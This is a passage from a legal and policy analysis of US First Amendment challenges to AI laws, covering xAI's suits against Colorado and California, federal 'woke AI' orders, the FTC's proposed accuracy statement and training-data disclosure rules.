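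xAI's most interesting argument is that an exemption in the law resembles the ordinance in *R.A.V.* The law did not count it as discrimination to use AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so xAI argues that the state punished one kind of unequal impact and permitted another. The comparison is strained, because the exemption was about how companies treat applicants, and St. Paul's ordinance was about what people express. The law would have regulated an essay by Grok attacking diversity programmes no more than one defending them, provided that no one used either to decide about a loan or a job. But the law could have covered some expression, such as the paragraph of opinion Grok produces when an employer asks it to summarise an applicant's writing.

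The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites another precedent, *Hurley*, in which the state also applied an anti-discrimination law to a speaker. The case is a fair warning to any state that treats a chatbot's ordinary conversation as discrimination. But Colorado's law applied to high-stakes decisions, and the Court in *Hurley* objected to applying an anti-discrimination law to a parade, not to applying one to hiring.

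If strict scrutiny applied, xAI would have a strong position. It argues that Colorado had less restrictive tools because federal and state laws already prohibit intentional discrimination in jobs, housing and credit. Colorado could reply that those laws mostly reach the employer or the bank, which may not know why the software it bought selects some applicants over others.

### The Justice Department joins in

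On April 24, the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. The government relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not on free speech, partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it a right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains the Justice Department's two theories. The department said that the law compelled discrimination, because developers could be liable for disparate impact (when a rule or tool disadvantages a group, whatever anyone intended), and that its exemption for diversity authorised discrimination. In the department's announcement (Justice Department, 2026), one official accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI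 stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

The theory about compulsion is that a developer worried about liability might treat people differently by race. If a hiring tool recommended 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, for example, the developer might raise the scores of Black applicants until the rates matched. But the developer might instead find that the tool gave weight to something irrelevant, such as an applicant's postcode, and drop that factor for everybody. Federal employment law has recognised disparate impact since 1971, so if the risk of race-conscious adjustment were enough to invalidate Colorado's law, it would also threaten much federal law.

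The government's complaint also contains some free-speech language. The Colorado Sun quotes its statement that the law "constrains the information that AI systems convey".

### How the case stands

The case has not ended, and no judge has ruled on any of xAI's arguments. On April 27, with the agreement of both sides, a magistrate judge paused the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the law. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers whatever replaced the law during that legislative session. xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. Weiser may not investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request.

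In May 2026, Colorado repealed the disputed provisions and replaced them with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps requirements for transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. It applies to technology that materially influences an important decision, and it gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data. The Colorado Attorney General's office published draft rules in August, took comments until at least October 26, and must finish them before the law takes effect, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

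National Law Review concludes that the change makes many of xAI's claims moot because it removed the duties at the centre of the lawsuit. The objection to compelled disclosure might survive in some form. As of November 16, 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket still listed the case as ongoing, and its only entry since the pause was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

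So the case has produced no precedent. But it showed that a company can threaten a law on hiring discrimination by describing it as a law about which views a chatbot may express, and that a legislature may retreat before a court decides whether that description is accurate. Colorado's politicians had wanted to change the law long before xAI sued, though, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the retreat.

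### The order against "woke AI"

xAI accused Colorado of imposing progressive views, while the federal government was pressing developers in the opposite direction. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes being historically accurate and indicating uncertainty. The order gives DEI as its example of a dogma that a neutral model must not favour.

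The order does not forbid anyone to filter training data or to sell a progressive chatbot to the public. It allows ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, and it accepts disclosure as one way to comply. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts and which documents to request from sellers, such as their acceptable use policies.

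A hate-speech filter is not an obvious violation. But if the filter removed more text from one side of the immigration debate, an official who disliked the result could call the developer's definition of hate speech an ideological judgement.

### Why buying is different from regulating

A law from Congress requiring every chatbot sold in America to be free of DEI would very likely be unconstitutional because, like the imaginary hate-speech statute, it would single out a viewpoint. The government has much more freedom when spending its own money. An agency that orders a training manual can decide what goes in it, and an agency that buys a chatbot to answer tax questions can insist that the chatbot not lecture people.

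The Court limited that freedom in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the government-funded programme. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it had let the government stop doctors in a federally funded family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion, since those doctors could still do so elsewhere. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it held that a county could not end a rubbish collector's contract to punish him for criticising the county board.

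These cases suggest that an agency can require the chatbot it buys to be neutral, but cannot refuse to buy from a company because of how the company's public chatbot answers or because its chief executive criticised the president.

This works for a system prompt, because a company can write one for the government and another for everyone else in an afternoon, but it works badly for pretraining data, because training a large model twice is extremely expensive. xAI says in its complaint that its consumer chatbot and its business products are built on the same Grok. A contract term about pretraining data would therefore tend to change the chatbot that everyone uses, the kind of spillover the Court objected to in 2013. A company could argue that such a term is really regulation. The government would answer that the company could turn down the contract and didn't have to use one model for all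 its customers. No court is known to have decided a case like this.

### Executive Order 14365 and the FTC

In December 2025, Trump also targeted state laws, through Executive Order 14365. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a bill, and a second attempt to pass a ban, in a defence bill, had also failed. The order sought a similar result without Congress. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". It named Colorado's law and suggested that it might force models to give false results.

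The FTC's response was due in March 2026 but came on July 1, after Colorado had repealed the provision in question. Its proposed statement is based on the idea that AI companies lead people to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains its model to serve an ideological goal may be deceiving its customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that this applies only to deliberate steering, not to a model's ordinary mistakes, and that a company can protect itself by disclosing what it does. The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

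This theory is cleverer than a ban on woke chatbots would be, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Moriarty, who once advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, reads the statement as concerning what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. On that reading, a company may make its chatbot as progressive as it likes if it doesn't suggest otherwise. But according to the FTC, nearly every AI company does suggest otherwise, just by selling a tool for answering questions. Moriarty points out that the commission rejected a similar theory in the *International Harvester* case, where its staff had argued that merely selling a product implied that it was reasonably safe.

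The theory applies whatever a company's politics. xAI advertises Grok as maximally truth-seeking, which is a more explicit promise than the implied one that worries the FTC. If xAI carried out Musk's plan to rewrite its training data and quietly removed well-supported facts he disliked, a future commission could use the statement against the company.

A hate-speech filter alone would be a weak basis for a case against a developer, because the developer would have to have used it to steer answers towards a hidden goal, and most filters remove too little to do that. Publishing the filter's definition and thresholds would reduce the legal risk further. Developers who keep these secret face more risk, especially if they also advertise their models as unbiased.

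The claim that federal law overrides state law is the weakest part of the argument. Federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Moriarty notes that a company could have obeyed both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had changed. The FTC says only that a federal scheme overrides a state law "to the extent it conflicts", which is true of every state law. It did suggest that Colorado's new law raises similar concerns, because a developer might still be liable when its customers discriminate.

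EPIC argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so obeying those laws can't be deceptive. It adds that only Congress can override the states, and that algorithmic discrimination is probably an unfair practice under the FTC Act. The first argument is somewhat weak, because people can expect a company to follow the law without knowing that doing so changes the answers they get.

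The statement also has a First Amendment problem. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the proposal, argues in Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that an agency comes close to dictating opinions when it decides which answers to disputed political questions are accurate and demands a warning label on the others. Arnold & Porter expects companies to also argue that words such as "objectivity" are too vague to enforce, and the FTC to reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims.

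Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal. Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and no final version is known. Even a final version would be a policy statement, which explains how an agency intends to use its powers but doesn't create new law.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Kenney told Stateline that the statement's real effect is "signaling and pressure". That pressure might lead a company that fears an investigation, or hopes for a contract, to change its training data without any law requiring it.

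A senator may call a chatbot racist, or woke, and ask its developer to fix it. The Supreme Court explained when such persuasion becomes coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, urged them to cut ties with the NRA. According to the NRA, she also told the insurer Lloyd's privately that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Courts should ask whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They should consider the official's tone and powers, any mention of consequences, and whether the company saw the conduct as a threat.

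By that standard, a president's general complaint about woke AI is probably persuasion. If an FTC official phoned a developer to say that an open investigation would go better once it restored certain pages to its training data, that would very likely be coercion. So would a state attorney general's hint that a lawsuit might be dropped if the company filtered more strictly. The FTC's proposal is harder to classify. The agency can take companies to court, but it published the proposal, invited objections, and left companies the option of disclosing what they do.

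Coercion can be hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts, many of them about COVID-19. By six votes to three, the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started before much of the pressure, so the users couldn't show that officials had caused particular removals or would probably cause more.

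This problem is much worse with training data. The social media users in *Murthy* knew which of their posts had disappeared, but writers and chatbot users normally can't tell what a developer has removed from a training set or whether an official asked for it. The developer would know and could sue, as xAI did in Colorado, but a company that sells to the government or is under investigation by an agency has strong reasons to make the change and keep quiet.

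## Can developers be made to disclose what they trained on and filtered out?

A disclosure law would make it harder for a company to change its training data quietly to please an official. Developers would still make every choice about the data, but they would have to describe those choices so that users could judge them. A historian who wants a chatbot trained on Nazi propaganda and a school that wants one trained on as little abusive text as possible could each look for a suitable product, without an official having to decide which of them was right.

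Disclosure laws appeal to people who distrust both laws that require filtering and laws that forbid it. But they also raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts allow many mandatory disclosures, such as ingredient lists and health warnings, but are much less tolerant when the subject is politically contentious, as hate speech is.

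### What California requires

California enacted AB 2013, the best-known American law of this kind, in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later, even a free one, has had to post online documentation about its training data. Jacqui Irwin, the bill's main sponsor, wanted to help consumers decide whether to trust a system, compare it with others and compensate for its weaknesses, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

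The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lists 12 items that the documentation must cover. Many of them concern copyright, privacy or dates. These say the most about curation:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
- the types of data they contain
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose
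- whether the developer used synthetic data

The item on cleaning is the only one that clearly covers filtering. A developer that removed hate speech would have to disclose that it had modified its data and give a purpose, such as making the chatbot less abusive. It would not have to publish its definition of hate speech, its threshold or the amount it removed. An earlier version of the bill required "a description of any cleaning", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law requires developers to disclose only "whether there was any" and, if so, its purpose.

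Another possible gap is that a company running its own web crawler could skip certain sites and argue that it had not modified a dataset, since the pages were never in one.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. As of January, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

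### What developers have posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its data. About other cleaning, it says only that it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its datasets and improve its models' "performance and accuracy". Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI removed duplicates, hate speech or every essay in favour of gun control.

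Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the items one by one. But according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), neither company names any dataset. Both describe broad categories, such as public information, data from other companies, data from users and synthetic data. Anthropic adds that it uses tools to obscure sensitive personal data where appropriate.

The commentator Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best from a large company but still falls short of the law. For example, Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude on "billions of tokens", although Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Johnston found nothing new and specific about how Anthropic processes its data. An AI detector classed the document as entirely machine-written. Johnston also blames the law, because it makes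 developers disclose dates that hardly matter but not the steps they take to filter out dangerous material.

Smaller companies have followed the same pattern. In its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), Inflection AI lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" as its sources and says they further its mission to combine emotional intelligence with raw intelligence.

Under AB 2013, companies have so far disclosed almost nothing about filtering for hate speech or bias. A user can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company filters for either. Ai2 had already told the public far more about Dolma without any such law, including the threshold of its hate classifier and how much text the filters removed. A stricter reading of AB 2013 might make companies disclose somewhat more, but a federal appeals court is now considering whether California may demand even the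 present summaries.

### Three tests for compelled speech

Much depends on whether a disclosure counts as commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling something. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, listed here from most lenient to strictest.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Facts that a business must disclose | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" information, reasonably related to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |
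| *Central Hudson* | Other regulation of commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to add that. *Central Hudson* (1980) was about a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Courts often call the test from that case intermediate scrutiny.

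Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* and very few survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied *Zauderer* and upheld a rule that phone shops must warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against California over notices it required from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial subject. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk, so scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial.

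*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows the effect most clearly. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated certain categories of posts, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and allowed the law. The Ninth Circuit decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law.

The appeals court objected that California had chosen the categories. Even a platform whose rules never used the term "hate speech" would have had to explain whether and how it dealt with such posts. That would have revealed its opinions on what the court called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that a state could require a platform to publish the terms of service and moderation policies it already had.

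### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect and over three months before it sued Colorado. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, that terms such as "high-level summary" were too vague, and that the law compelled speech.

On the last point, xAI claimed that the law was less neutral than it looked. A legislative analysis of the bill had mentioned "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI argued that California wanted to expose such data so that developers would change it, and was therefore indirectly trying to influence the opinions Grok expresses.

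Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this on March 4, 2026, when he refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his order. He noted that the remark about biases came from a trade-union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in the law dictates what developers put in their data or suggests a plan to censor models. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a developer had used medical texts, which is not a political question. Some people may avoid a model because they think its data is politically biased, but Bernal thought they were entitled to.

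Bernal is right about the text of the law, though a disclosure rule can influence a developer without ordering anything. A company that must disclose that it trained on a notorious forum may drop the forum to avoid bad publicity. Pressure from customers and journalists is hard to see as a First Amendment violation, because they are using their own freedom to criticise. It would be different if an attorney general used the disclosures to threaten companies whose sources he disliked. *Vullo* already gives a company grounds to challenge such a threat, so courts don't need to strike down the disclosure law to prevent it.

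Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, so strict scrutiny did not apply. He was inclined to think they were also factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

Under that test, California needed to show that the summaries would be useful. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything from them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that later evidence might show that the summaries help consumers very little or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning.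 But a company must show that it is *likely* to win before a court will block a law this early, so Bernal denied the request.

The disclosures companies have posted could help either side. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to argue that compliance exposes trade secrets. However, a summary too general to help rivals may not help customers much either, and xAI could then ask what interest the law advances. If California demands more detail to make the summaries useful, the trade-secret argument gets stronger. This would matter less under *Zauderer*, which requires only a reasonable link between the law and its purpose.

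### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny. It argues that a summary of training data doesn't propose a sale and that it has no commercial reason to publish one. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it also says that the only interest California offered was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough to justify compelling speech.

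Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit group, filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and organisations. The group replies that businesses rarely want to make the disclosures that governments require, and that no tobacco company has a commercial reason to warn its customers about cancer. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February, while arguing that the data was a trade secret.

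An ingredient label is a good comparison for disclosing training sources but a weaker one for disclosing filters. The label lists what is in the food, while people who worry about filtering want to know what the developer left out and why. Requiring developers to disclose that is more like requiring a newspaper to list the kinds of letters it refuses to print and give its reasons.

xAI pressed a version of this point. The law asks for the "intended purpose" of any cleaning, and xAI compares that to the explanations California demanded in *X Corp.* The group answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of deleting duplicates, but Musk's plan to have Grok correct the "corpus of human knowledge" was also a form of cleaning, and its purpose was very controversial. The group's better argument is that AB 2013 lets developers describe their purposes in their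 own words. It doesn't mention hate speech, racism or any other disputed category, so a company can answer truthfully without adopting the state's terms.

Other supporters focused on the need for information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief, which argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that help accurate information about products to circulate. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the AI policy research group CAIDP, argues that removing certain texts may be the best protection against people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that without disclosure outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. Outsiders also need disclosure to tell whether a developer has removed hate speech, though OpenAI's summary wouldn't show whether it had removed either kind of text.

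California's lawyers argue that the summaries help people work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). This defence is slightly awkward because xAI could cite it as evidence that the law was about bias all along. Still, helping users notice a bias is very different from telling a developer which biases to remove.

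In its reply, xAI argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources. But it has posted a summary in California. Its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the European Union, also discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including scientific texts, legal documents, social media posts and source code. Those categories are too broad to help a competitor much, which suggests that xAI can describe its data without revealing its most valuable secrets.

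The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question matters because the statute says that summaries must include the 12 items but are not limited to them. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision, and developers still had to comply with the law. The court is reviewing only Bernal's refusal to block the law temporarily, and he has paused the rest of the case in the meantime.

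Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that if the court applies strict scrutiny and finds a violation, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including California's and New York's laws on AI safety reports. A bill in Congress would also require developers to disclose where their training data comes from.

A recent decision on climate disclosure suggests that the Ninth Circuit may distinguish between kinds of disclosure. In November 2026, it allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company can measure its own emissions fairly directly, while forecasting financial risk takes much more judgement. AB 2013 mostly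 asks for facts that a developer can also establish fairly directly.

### A law requiring a definition of hate speech

If a state went further and required every developer to publish its definition of hate speech, those definitions would be much more informative than anything companies have posted under AB 2013. A reader could probably use a developer's definition to predict whether its filter would remove the sentence accusing Democrats of using asylum as a cover for bringing in foreigners.

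The law would probably fail, at least in the Ninth Circuit. The state would have chosen a disputed category, as California did in *X Corp.*, and a developer with no definition would have to write one, taking a position on a political question it might prefer to avoid. A court would very likely apply strict scrutiny. A law that made developers assess whether their data was biased would have a similar weakness. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

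The state could instead require developers to publish only the definitions they already use. *X Corp.* offers some support, since the court thought existing moderation policies might be commercial speech. But a platform's policy sets out what customers may post, so it resembles the terms of a sale. A filtering definition may exist only in an internal prompt or in instructions to annotators, and publishing it would reveal an opinion the company never meant to make public.

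A safer law could require a developer to describe, in its own words, any rule by which it removed text because of the views expressed, and to estimate how much text each rule removed, without mentioning hate speech. The state would then be asking the same factual question of a company that filtered out racist propaganda and one that filtered out what it considered "woke" falsehoods. Such a law would still be harder to defend in court than AB 2013, because it would single out filtering choices based on opinion.

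Developers challenging a disclosure requirement would also have to be careful how they described their filtering. If a court accepts that filtering is protected because it expresses a judgement about which views to exclude, forcing the developer to explain that judgement looks more like questioning an editor than labelling a product. A company that describes its filter as routine technical cleaning has a weaker objection to disclosing it and a weaker claim that the First Amendment protects it.

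The amount of detail required also matters. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures that Texas and Florida required from platforms would unduly burden expression. Requiring developers to explain every removal from a training set would be unreasonable, because there can be billions of them. Publishing a few rules and approximate totals would take very little work. But a developer could avoid even that by buying a classifier and never writing down what counts as hateful, so a useful law would also have to require disclosure of the classifier's name and threshold.
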